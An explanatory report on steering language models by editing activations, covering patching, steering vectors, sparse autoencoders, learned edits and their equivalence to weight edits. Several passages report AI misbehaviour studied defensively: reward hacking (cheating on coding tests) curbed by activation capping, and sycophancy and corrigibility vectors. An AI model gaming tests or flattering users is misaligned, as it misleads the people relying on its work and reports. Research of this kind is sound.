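# Controlling neural networks by changing their activations at inference time

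## Activations, weights and two ways to change a model

Activation editing changes what a neural network does by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. The older and more common method is to alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Either method can make a chatbot more polite or make it say that the Colosseum is in Paris. The two methods differ in where the change is made, how long it lasts and which inputs it affects.

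A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights, also called parameters, are the stored numbers that control this arithmetic. Training sets them, and a developer who publishes an open model is in effect publishing a large file of weights. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. This report mostly concerns large language models, which continue a text by predicting one small piece at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design introduced in 2017.

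### From a sentence to a prediction

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to explain how a language model processes text. The model completes the prompt with "Rome". It first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads. A common word is usually a single token, but "Colosseum" takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and other models split it differently. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In LLaMA-3-8B, a smaller related model, each vector has 4,096 entries and 32 layers process it in turn (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026, *Tensor Methods for Language Models*).

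A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream, and point out that it is simply the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Write a for what attention adds and m for what the MLP adds. The vector that leaves the last of 32 layers is then

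x₃₂ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₃₂ + m₃₂

This is why adding a vector is such a natural way to intervene. An engineer who puts one more term into the sum does what every layer does anyway, and the new term stays there for all later layers to read unless one of them cancels it. (Each part rescales the vector to a standard size before reading it, so what counts is how large the new term is next to the rest.)

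The MLP processes each position separately, using the same weights for every token. Attention is the only operation that mixes tokens (Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026, *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*), so any information about the Colosseum in the vector at the final "of" must have come through attention. At every position, attention computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For the token at position t, it scores that token and each earlier one by taking the dot product of the query at t with their keys. It then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, with the weight for position i proportional to exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each key. Position t receives the weighted average of the values, after one more matrix multiplication. A mask keeps later tokens out of the average, so "city" can receive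 information from "Colosseum" but not the other way around. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own weights.

After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 tokens in LLaMA-3-8B). The scores are converted into probabilities, and "Rome" gets the highest. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so a reply of 300 tokens takes about 300 forward passes.

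The software stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. These keys and values never change, because they don't depend on later tokens. The software fills the cache while it processes the prompt. After that, it processes only the newest token at each step and adds that token's keys and values to the cache. It no longer needs the queries and residual streams of past tokens. In LLaMA-3-8B, each of the 32 layers stores a 128-number key and a 128-number value for each of 8 heads, or 65,536 numbers per token across all layers.

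The cache also carries activation edits forward. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a change at layer 20 alters the activations in the layers above it at the same position. Those layers then add altered keys and values to the cache, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Engineers usually repeat the edit at every new token, and the effects can accumulate and degrade the text. Belitsky and colleagues therefore edit the cache itself, once, after the model has read the prompt.

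An edit can also affect later steps through the text, because it can change which token the model picks, and that token becomes part of the model's input for the next step. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that a brief edit at the start can affect how a model formats its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Its experiments could not show whether the effect persisted through the altered internal state or through the tokens already written.

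### Changing one run, changing every run

Lincroft and colleagues also use the Colosseum prompt to show what an activation edit can do. They run the model on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and record the layer-20 vector at the token "Tower". Then they run the Colosseum prompt and replace the vector computed at layer 20 with the recorded one. The model now outputs "Paris". Replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another is called activation patching. It doesn't change the weights, so the model still outputs "Rome" when the Colosseum prompt is next run without the patch.

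A weight edit works differently because the model uses the same weights for every input. LLaMA-3-8B has about 8.03 billion weights and uses nearly all of them to process each token. Changing some of them so that the model places the Colosseum in Paris also changes its computation on text about tax forms, though perhaps too little for anyone to notice.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, go through the usual ways of editing weights:

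- Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and lets all the weights move. Developers also do this with human ratings in place of correct answers, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. A matrix W becomes W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; a correction of rank 16 holds 131,072, less than one per cent of that.

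Other methods, called locate-and-edit methods, change a model's answers about individual facts; the best known are ROME and MEMIT. The MLPs hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's weights, and researchers have argued that they store some of the model's factual knowledge. A locate-and-edit method finds the MLP layers that matter for a given fact, often by a form of activation patching, and then calculates a small change to their weights that makes the model give a new answer.

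Prompting changes a model's input, which changes its activations indirectly and leaves its weights the same. Because prompting takes few resources, it is the alternative that an activation edit most often has to outperform.

Ostermann and colleagues count reversibility among the advantages of steering, which means editing activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. The operator can restore the original model by no longer adding the vector, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo. The contrast with LoRA is weak, though, because a LoRA correction can also be removed if it has been kept separate. An activation edit also need not be local. Adding the same vector on every run changes the model for every user, much as if the vector were one of the weights. The two approaches are also combined in practice. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language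 Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) describe a method that finds a direction for honesty in the activations and then trains a LoRA correction to push activations that way. They prefer the name "representation engineering" to "activation steering" partly because it covers such cases.

### Concepts as directions

To steer a model, one has to choose a vector to add to its activations, which have thousands of dimensions. Most people start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The standard example comes from older work on word vectors, where adding a fixed male-to-female vector to the vector for "king" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". If a model also represents honesty as a direction, one can find it by averaging the model's activations on honest prompts and subtracting the average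 on dishonest ones.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, does not hold up. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but grants that directions often work as an approximation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some language models place numbers along a spiral. A recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one step at a time, encoded positions in a sequence as something like the layers of an onion. Sometimes researchers find no simple structure. In the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for example, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the one between a company and its chief executive was not. Whether a relation is linear seems to depend on how often the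 two names occur together in the training data, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

The best-known exception is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reported that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such a circle to count forward from one day to another. It also treated the circle as continuous, so that late Monday would lie slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, and found otherwise. Mentioning a time of day moved the activation by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. When they pushed the activation round the circle at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day but changed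 quickly between days. Pushing it along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train. The days therefore look like seven separate states arranged in a ring, and steering to the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday produces an activation that ordinary text does not seem to produce.

The remaining claim is the weak form, that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that this can hardly be refuted, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They prefer to ask about one model, layer, concept and set of inputs at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses under one name.

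How a concept is defined can affect how accurately a linear classifier reads it from a model's activations. Researchers trained a small transformer on records of the board game Othello, then used a linear classifier to try to read the state of the board from its activations. The classifier was right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time when it labelled pieces as black or white, but 99 per cent of the time when it labelled them by whether they belonged to the player about to move.

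Even 99 per cent accuracy would not show that the network uses the direction. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims that the literature often conflates: that a linear classifier can read a concept off the activations, and that the later layers rely on it to produce the output. Only an intervention can test the second claim. They also point out that the main theorems in favour of linear directions cover the last layer, while steering tends to work best in the middle layers. So for now, experiments support steering along directions more than theory does. Ostermann and colleagues accept this and argue that rough, local linearity is enough.

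### Early history

The idea of editing activations is older than large language models. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to produce pictures from a random input vector, and found that they could change the faces it drew by doing arithmetic on those vectors. This changes the network's input, but they also edited its activations. They marked 52 windows in a set of 150 generated bedrooms, fitted a classifier to find which channels of a late layer responded to windows, and switched off 200 of them. The network mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict Amazon product reviews and noticed that one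 of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096. When they held the unit at 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they held it at −1, it wrote negative ones that occasionally included a kind sentence.

In language models, editing activations first served as a research tool. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", and it assigned "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. With "man" in place of "nurse", it preferred "he". They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set single neurons or attention heads to the values they take under "man", and measured how much each one changed the answer. A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect.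 *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists many studies from 2020 onwards that use the same operation, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In 2022 and 2023, the focus shifted from explaining models to controlling them. The first steering vectors for language models were found by optimisation. In 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that it could be enough to subtract the activations for a prompt such as "Hate" from those for "Love" and add the difference while the model writes. By 2025 Wehner and colleagues could draw on more than 130 papers, more than 100 of which had appeared within a year.

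### What the evidence has to settle

The Colosseum edit worked on the one prompt tested, but a proper patching experiment covers many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. It is also unclear what the edit changed. When Lincroft and colleagues applied the unembedding step early, to the layer-20 vector, the closest token was "France", and "Paris" came third. The edit may have moved the Colosseum to Paris, moved it to France, or swapped it for another monument, and the answer "Paris" fits all three. The edit could also have had side effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction drawn from a limited set of contrasting examples can also capture incidental differences between them. The example also doesn't show whether a weight edit would have worked better. Ostermann and colleagues found that researchers mostly compare steering methods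 with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

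## How an activation edit is made

To edit activations, an engineer chooses an operation, a place in the network, and usually a direction to apply the operation along. *ReFT* (2024), which introduced a family of trained edits, describes every such intervention with a function Φ that maps one vector to another, a set of token positions P, and a layer l. The software runs the model up to layer l, applies Φ to the residual stream at the positions in P, and runs the remaining layers on the result.

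### Operations on a vector

Most choices of Φ use a direction d, a vector of length one. The component of an activation h along d measures how far h extends in that direction. It equals the dot product h·d, found by multiplying the matching entries of h and d and adding the results.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to illustrate an edit. Let h = (2, 1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so that h·d = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Let g = (0, 1, 5) be a donor, an activation recorded in another run.

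| Operation | Formula | Result | New component along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a vector | h + αd, with α = 3 | (3.8, 3.4, 0) | 5 |
| Project out d | h − (h·d)d | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Set the component to c | h − (h·d)d + cd, with c = 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 0) | 1 |
| Cap the component at τ | h − max(0, h·d − τ)d, with τ = 1 | (1.4, 0.2, 0) | 1 |
| Replace h with the donor | g | (0, 1, 5) | 0.8 |
| Replace only the component | h + (g·d − h·d)d | (1.28, 0.04, 0) | 0.8 |

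Adding a vector keeps all of h. Subtracting 3d would restore it, and two inputs with components of 2 and 0 along d end up at 5 and 3, as far apart as before. But the rest of h becomes a smaller share of the total. The part of h at right angles to d is (0.8, −0.6, 0), which has length 1. That is 45 per cent of the length of h but only 20 per cent of the length of the sum, so after the usual rescaling this part reaches the next layer at less than half its former strength. This is probably one reason why strong steering damages text. Some implementations shrink the sum back to the length of h, as *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) does, which here gives about (1.67, 1.49, 0). Shrinking doesn't restore the original balance between the part along d and the rest, but whatever later layers add counts for as much as it would have without the edit.

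Projection removes only h's component along d, so activations that differed only in that component become identical. Later layers can add a component along d again, so a single projection does not guarantee that it stays at zero. Zero is also not always a neutral value. If the component is usually near 2 on ordinary text, then 0 is as unusual as 4, and it may be better to set the component to a typical value, which loses the same information as projection.

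A cap loses less because it leaves most activations unchanged. It removes only the amount by which an activation's component along d exceeds a threshold. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) uses a cap on the open model Qwen3.5-27B to discourage reward hacking, which here means passing a coding test by cheating. In that paper, d points towards cheating. A cap of 1 leaves the activation (−1, 1, 0) unchanged because its component is 0.2, whereas setting the component to 1 would move the activation to (−0.52, 1.64, 0). A floor raises only the components that are below a threshold.

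Papers name these edits inconsistently. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses "activation capping" for an edit that keeps the component along a direction from falling below a minimum, which Meek and colleagues would call a floor. The direction represents a chatbot's usual assistant persona. To choose the minimum, the paper measured the component in 912,000 responses, some from the assistant and some from other characters the model played. The 25th percentile was close to the assistant's average, which made it a reasonable minimum. The edit was useful only when applied at several layers at once.

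Replacement, the operation behind activation patching, discards h entirely. Information about the original prompt survives only at other positions and in what earlier layers have already passed on. Replacement also copies everything else in the donor, such as the 5 in the last entry of g. Replacing only the component along one direction avoids this. *ReFT* gives the general form, h + Rᵀ(Rg − Rh), where the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors. This edit copies the donor's components along those directions and keeps the rest of h.

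### Learned transforms

The main method in *ReFT*, called LoReFT, has the same form but needs no donor:

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Gradient descent adjusts R, W and b, with the model's own weights frozen, until the edited model gives the right answers on a set of examples. With a single direction, R is d and W is a single vector w, so the edit sets the component along d to w·h + b, which depends on the input. Several rows of the table are special cases: w = 0 sets the component to b, w = 0 with b = 0 projects it out, and w = d adds the fixed vector bd. Training can therefore produce any of these edits or something in between.

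A simpler variant, DiReFT, drops the subtraction and the requirement that the directions be at right angles to each other. It computes h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b), which is close to LoRA applied to activations instead of weights. According to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), an edit of this family with r directions has 2rn + 1 trainable numbers for activations of n entries, compared with n + 1 for a plain steering vector and its strength. With 4,096 entries and four directions, the totals are about 32,800 and 4,100.

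Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount, which fits only if the undesired and desired activations are equally spread out. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) found that toxic and harmless sentences produce different spreads in the small model Gemma2-2B. Their method, Linear-AcT, borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. It scales and shifts each number a in the activation separately, mapping it to ωa + β.

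Suppose an activation a takes the values 0, 2 and 4 on toxic sentences and 5, 6 and 7 on harmless ones. Linear-AcT sorts both lists, pairs their values in order and fits the line ωa + β, which gives ω = 0.5 and β = 5. This sends 0 to 5 and 4 to 7. A steering vector would add the difference between the averages, which is 4, and send 0 to 4 and 4 to 8, both outside the range of the harmless values. Linear-AcT's strength λ mixes the old value with the new, (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β), and runs from 0 to 1, whereas most steering vectors have no natural maximum strength.

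Linear-AcT is simple, but it ignores how activation values vary together, and a straight line cannot fit values that form two clusters. When Rodríguez and colleagues edit many layers, they fit the maps in order, each on activations that the earlier maps have already changed. Otherwise, the later maps would be fitted to activations that the edited network no longer produces.

### Finding a steering vector

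In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) make a steering vector from only two prompts, a method they call Activation Addition. In one example, they use "Love" and "Hate", padding the shorter prompt so that both have the same number of tokens. They run the model on each prompt, record the residual stream entering a chosen layer, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, which gives one vector for each token position. They multiply these vectors by a coefficient, typically below 15, and add them at the same layer while the model processes the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration of love.

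Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, object that Activation Addition does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, and average over hundreds of pairs to dilute incidental differences. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice. One copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They record the activation at that letter and compute

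v = (1/N) Σ [a(question, behaviour letter) − a(question, opposite letter)]

over the N questions. The wording of each question cancels out. The letters themselves cancel only if the behaviour is sometimes answer A and sometimes answer B, which is why Wehner and colleagues advise randomising the order.

On 50 new questions per behaviour, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had much less effect. Adding it changed the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it changed the probability to 0.56. But in free conversation, a sycophancy vector made the smaller 7B model praise a diet of nothing but dessert. So averaging does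 not guarantee a vector that works, and an effect that is obvious in ordinary text can fail to show up in multiple-choice tests.

Another option is to train a probe, a classifier that tells the two groups of activations apart. A linear probe learns one weight per entry, and those weights form a direction, which can differ from the direction between the averages. If the groups differ in an entry that also varies a lot within each group, that entry still contributes to the difference between the averages, but the probe may give it little weight. Wehner and colleagues also report the objection that a probe gives a direction but not the distance needed to move one group onto the other.

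Unlike the methods so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to name a behaviour and collect examples of it. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of features. Its encoder gives each feature a strength, fᵢ(h) = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a constant vector plus Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength, so most features stay at zero on any given token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

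Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and its decoder direction dᵢ could then serve as a steering vector. Replacing h with its reconstruction would lose information, because the SAEs were only guaranteed to capture 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a simpler edit, which adds a constant amount of dᵢ to h and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

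Training an SAE takes a lot of computing power, and the SAE may have no feature for the concept an engineer wants. In the largest SAE, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Anthropic also points out that researchers select features by the contexts in which they are active, and that those contexts may not match the behaviour the features produce.

Gradient descent starts from the behaviour itself. The engineer writes down some completions that the model should produce and some that it should not, and adjusts v until adding it makes the former likely and the latter unlikely. In symbols, training minimises

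−Σ log p(wanted token) − Σ log(1 − p(unwanted token))

where p is the probability under the steered model. Meek and colleagues used 108 sentences in which Qwen3.5-27B commits itself to cheating, and paired each with six short honest alternatives. Training ignores a completion once its loss is low enough. Without this stop, a few examples could drive the vector so far that the model's text becomes incoherent. They trained one vector for addition and another with the cap already in place, so that each learned under the operation in which it would later serve.

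Optimised vectors can be hard to interpret. Meek and colleagues used a tool that lists the tokens a direction promotes, and found that their difference between averages promoted "trick" and "disguise", while one of the optimised vectors promoted mostly digits. Optimised vectors are also not unique. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained vectors several times and got different directions every time.

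Stoehr and colleagues also learned a single multiplier for each location, which changes h to (1 + βα)h, where α is the learned number and β is the strength. This can strengthen, weaken or reverse the existing activation but cannot add anything new to it. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this method requires 912 learned numbers, compared with 1,459,200 for a vector at each location. On two artificial tasks, the multipliers changed the model's answer about as well as the vectors did, without disturbing other tokens more.

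### What the model is about to do

Many recipes take their activations from text in which the desired behaviour has already appeared. Ye, Ran and colleagues (July 2026) found in *Where Steering Signals Come From* that this is often a poor choice. They steered three models of 7 to 9 billion weights towards 20 targets, such as mentioning coffee, sounding angry or refusing. They changed only the text and token positions from which they took the activations, and searched the same range of layers and strengths each time. They scored each choice by the share of answers that showed the target and were still readable.

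| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The two upper figures in the "Last token" column give the cleanest comparison because the instruction and question are the same. One activation comes from just before the answer and the other from its end. Using the one from the end halves the success rate. Ye and colleagues conclude that an activation works better as a source when it reflects what the model is about to do than when it records what the model has just done.

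The 0.426 in the middle row looks like a counterexample, and on Qwen2.5-7B this source even did slightly better than the last token of the prompt (0.527 against 0.506). Their explanation is that a long answer contains many points at which the model is about to continue the behaviour, such as just before each new emoji in a reply full of them. To test this, they took the direction found just before the behaviour and projected it out of the answer-based vectors. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points for the source with instruction, question and answer.

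They also tried tasks that end as soon as the model has answered, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", it has nothing left to prepare. Vectors from just before the answer steered far better than vectors from text that included it. (This comparison also switched from the last token to an average, so it is less clean than the one in the table.)

An activation from just before the answer still contains much that is unrelated to the target, such as the question and the chat format. In Gemma-2-9B, it had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the activation for the same ending without any instruction or examples, where 1 would mean the same direction. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract this second activation from the first, a step they call tail subtraction. For vectors built from averages, using tail subtraction instead of subtracting ordinary negative examples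 raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma and from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama-3.1-8B.

These are the best scores across all the layers and strengths Ye and colleagues tried, so a user who has to fix the settings in advance should expect lower scores. When the researchers chose the settings on separate questions, activations from just before the answer still beat averages over finished answers. They did not test larger models, and they mention an earlier study of a few personality traits that reached a different conclusion. Contrastive Activation Addition changes several behaviours even though it reads its activations after the answer letter has appeared, so reading them earlier seems better but not necessary.

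In their reward-hacking experiments, Meek and colleagues found that the component along their cheating direction was especially volatile shortly before the model cheated or announced that it would. They also found that activations for deciding to cheat and for deciding not to had a good deal in common (a cosine similarity of 0.35), perhaps because both occur when the model is about to finish its reasoning. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part.

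### Choosing the layer, positions and strength

The model may not yet have formed the concept if the edit comes too early, and few layers remain to act on the change if it comes too late. Most people therefore edit a single layer near the middle. For example, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 so that half the network can still respond. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of the 7B model and found the largest effects around layer 13 of 32. Activations for refusing and complying separated rather suddenly at layer 10 in that model. But the best layer depends on the concept. Turner and colleagues made GPT-2 XL talk about weddings most reliably at layer 6 of 48, with more than 90 per cent success, and the effect declined at later layers.

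*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) measured how much an instruction in the prompt changes the activations of later tokens. The change grew towards the later layers and varied a lot between tokens, and in some layers almost only the first few tokens of the question changed. A single vector added equally everywhere cannot reproduce that pattern, but the measurements may help in choosing which layer to steer. In 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that earlier researchers had chosen for steering was either the last one where the prompt made a large contribution or the one after it.

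An engineer can edit the activations at every token, or only at the prompt tokens, the last prompt token, or the tokens the model generates. The effect of a given edit strength depends on this choice. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths up to 3 in a LLaMA model when editing every token and up to 5 when editing the whole prompt, but up to 80 when editing only the last prompt token or only the output. Editing the whole prompt also changes how the model processes the user's question, which Anthropic lists as a drawback of its feature-steering experiments.

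Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, partly because some researchers scale the vector to length one and others don't. A coefficient of 2 might have a mild effect on one model and make another's output unusable. People usually try a range of values and stop before the text becomes incoherent. Anthropic found that steering Claude 3 Sonnet with factors between −5 and 5 did little harm to its scores on a general knowledge test, for all 29 features it tried. It also helps to run the whole procedure at strength zero, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* does, to check that the steering software does not itself change the output.

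Each new token takes a new position, so the choice of positions also determines how long the edit lasts. The edit can be repeated at every new token, but gated methods switch it on and off from token to token, and prefix steering stops it after the first few.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

Editing the activations of only a few tokens can work because later tokens attend to the altered keys and values. If an engineer adds a vector r to one token's residual stream, that token's key in the next layer changes by W_K r and its value by W_V r, ignoring the rescaling step. W_K and W_V are the weight matrices that produce keys and values.

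The changes to the key and the value have different effects. Suppose a later token gives the edited token 20 per cent of its attention. If the key change does not alter the edited token's score, the later token receives an extra 0.2 × W_V r. If the key change raises the score by 0.69, the exponential of the score doubles, and the edited token's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or one third. The later token then receives one third of the new value and correspondingly less from everything else. An edit can thus change both what a token passes on and how much attention other tokens give it. The same edit may affect two later tokens differently because their queries differ.

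*One Token Can Be Enough* uses this to relate steering to prompting. It proves that adding a suitable r to one existing token's activation can make an attention head produce exactly the output it would have produced with one more token in the prompt. The proof requires that some change to the activation alters the key's dot product with this query without altering the value, so that the two can be tuned separately. It covers one head at one layer with all other activations held fixed, and does not show that steering can imitate a prompt throughout a model.

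The same analysis shows how a stronger edit to one token can replace weaker edits to several. Suppose a later token gives three edited tokens 20, 10 and 10 per cent of its attention, and the edit does not change these shares. Adding r to all three then has the same effect on that attention head as adding 2r to the first alone, because 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 is twice 0.2. Of the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the one calculated this way matched the repeated edits most closely. It was not necessarily the best strength for changing behaviour, because repeated edits also alter the tokens that follow, and matching them closely may do the same damage to the model's other abilities.

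## Mathematical results: when an activation edit equals a weight edit

If an engineer applies the same simple activation edit to every token on every run, a small change to the weights can often have exactly the same effect. Weight changes can match other activation edits only approximately, or only for one token at a time.

### Edits that fold into the weights

Each layer of a transformer contains several smaller units that compute y = Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a stored vector, the bias. Suppose an engineer adds a steering vector v to y at every position. The result is

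Wx + b + v = Wx + (b + v)

so replacing b with b + v gives the same output for every input. All later computation then receives the same numbers, and the two models behave identically. This also works for the residual stream. The last thing a layer adds to the stream is the output of its MLP, so adding v to the stream after layer 20 is the same as adding v to the final bias of that layer's MLP. Llama and Gemma models have no such bias, as Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, so there the engineer has to put one in.

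*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) uses this identity to write ordinary weight edits, LoRA and steering as one formula. Each method changes a unit's output by a strength times (ΔW)x + Δb. An ordinary weight edit changes both W and b, LoRA changes only W, and steering changes only b. Xu and colleagues then varied the strength of all three in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The log-odds of the desired answer over its opposite rose linearly at low strengths and levelled off at high ones. The total probability of the two answers, a rough measure of whether the model was still doing the task, was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. The curves had much the same shape for all three methods. This does not follow from the formula alone, which leaves out how the rest of the network responds. The result suggests that a weight edit that is too strong damages text in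 much the same way as strong steering.

Projection folds into the weights too. Let d be a direction of length one that represents formality in y. Projecting it out gives

y − d(d·y) = (I − ddᵀ)y = (I − ddᵀ)Wx + (I − ddᵀ)b

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and ddᵀ is the matrix with dᵢdⱼ in row i and column j. The engineer can therefore replace W with (I − ddᵀ)W. The engineer also replaces the bias b with (I − ddᵀ)b, because an unedited bias could add some formality back.

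For example, take d = (0.6, 0.8), no bias, and a matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The input x = (1, 1) gives Wx = (2, 1), which has a component of 2 along d. Removing that component leaves (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix has rows (1.28, −0.48) and (−0.96, 0.36), and multiplying it by x gives (0.8, −0.6) directly. The change to W is −d(dᵀW), a column times a row, so it is a rank-one update.

Both identities are cases of a rule that Zhu and Khalili (2026) state in *WAQS*. An edit folds into the weights if it is affine, meaning that it has the form My + c for a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c. The new weights are MW and the new bias is Mb + c. For an edit to the input x instead, they are WM and b + Wc. Most of the simple operations on activations pass this test:

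| Edit to y = Wx + b at every position | New matrix | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| Add v | W | b + v |
| Project out d | (I − ddᵀ)W | (I − ddᵀ)b |
| Set the component along d to c | (I − ddᵀ)W | (I − ddᵀ)b + cd |
| Scale and shift each entry, as in Linear-AcT | ΩW, where Ω has the scale factors on its diagonal | Ωb + β |
| Cap the component along d | none | none |

A trained LoReFT edit is affine as well, so it also folds in if it runs at every position.

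### Where the equality breaks

A transformer uses the same W and b for every token, so no fixed change to W and b can reproduce an activation edit made only at the last token of the prompt, or only at the tokens of the reply. If two positions have the same input x, fixed weights must give both the same output, while the activation edit can change the output at just one of them.

The cap also cannot be reproduced by editing existing weights, but for a different reason. It leaves every activation below the threshold unchanged, and an affine map that leaves a whole region unchanged must leave everything unchanged, so the cap is not affine. Projection also removes more from some activations than from others, but it is linear, whereas the cap bends at the threshold. The cap subtracts max(0, h·d − τ)d, which a single-neuron MLP would compute, so a permanent version would need an extra neuron.

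Projection in the residual stream is hard to reproduce by editing weights. Suppose an engineer projects out the formality direction d once, after layer 20. The stream there is the sum of a starting vector and 40 contributions, two from each layer, and any of these may have a component along d. Editing the last matrix in layer 20 removes that component from only one contribution. Editing the table of starting vectors and every matrix that has written to the stream removes it from the whole sum, but it also removes formality from the inputs to the first 20 layers, which the activation edit leaves unchanged. Zhu and Khalili attribute the difficulty to the path that carries the old stream forward, which has no weight matrix to edit.

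The equality returns if the activation edit removes d from the starting vector and again after every addition. The stream then never has a component along d, so it makes no difference whether the engineer removes d from each contribution or from the sum. The matching weight edit multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by I − ddᵀ, and treats the starting vectors and any biases the same way. (Even this fails in Gemma models, which rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream.)

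### Small changes to a gated MLP

Fine-tuning changes many matrices at once, with nonlinear steps between them. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask how closely an activation edit can follow it, starting with the MLP. The MLPs in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models are gated, which means that they compute

GLU(h) = W_d m, with m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

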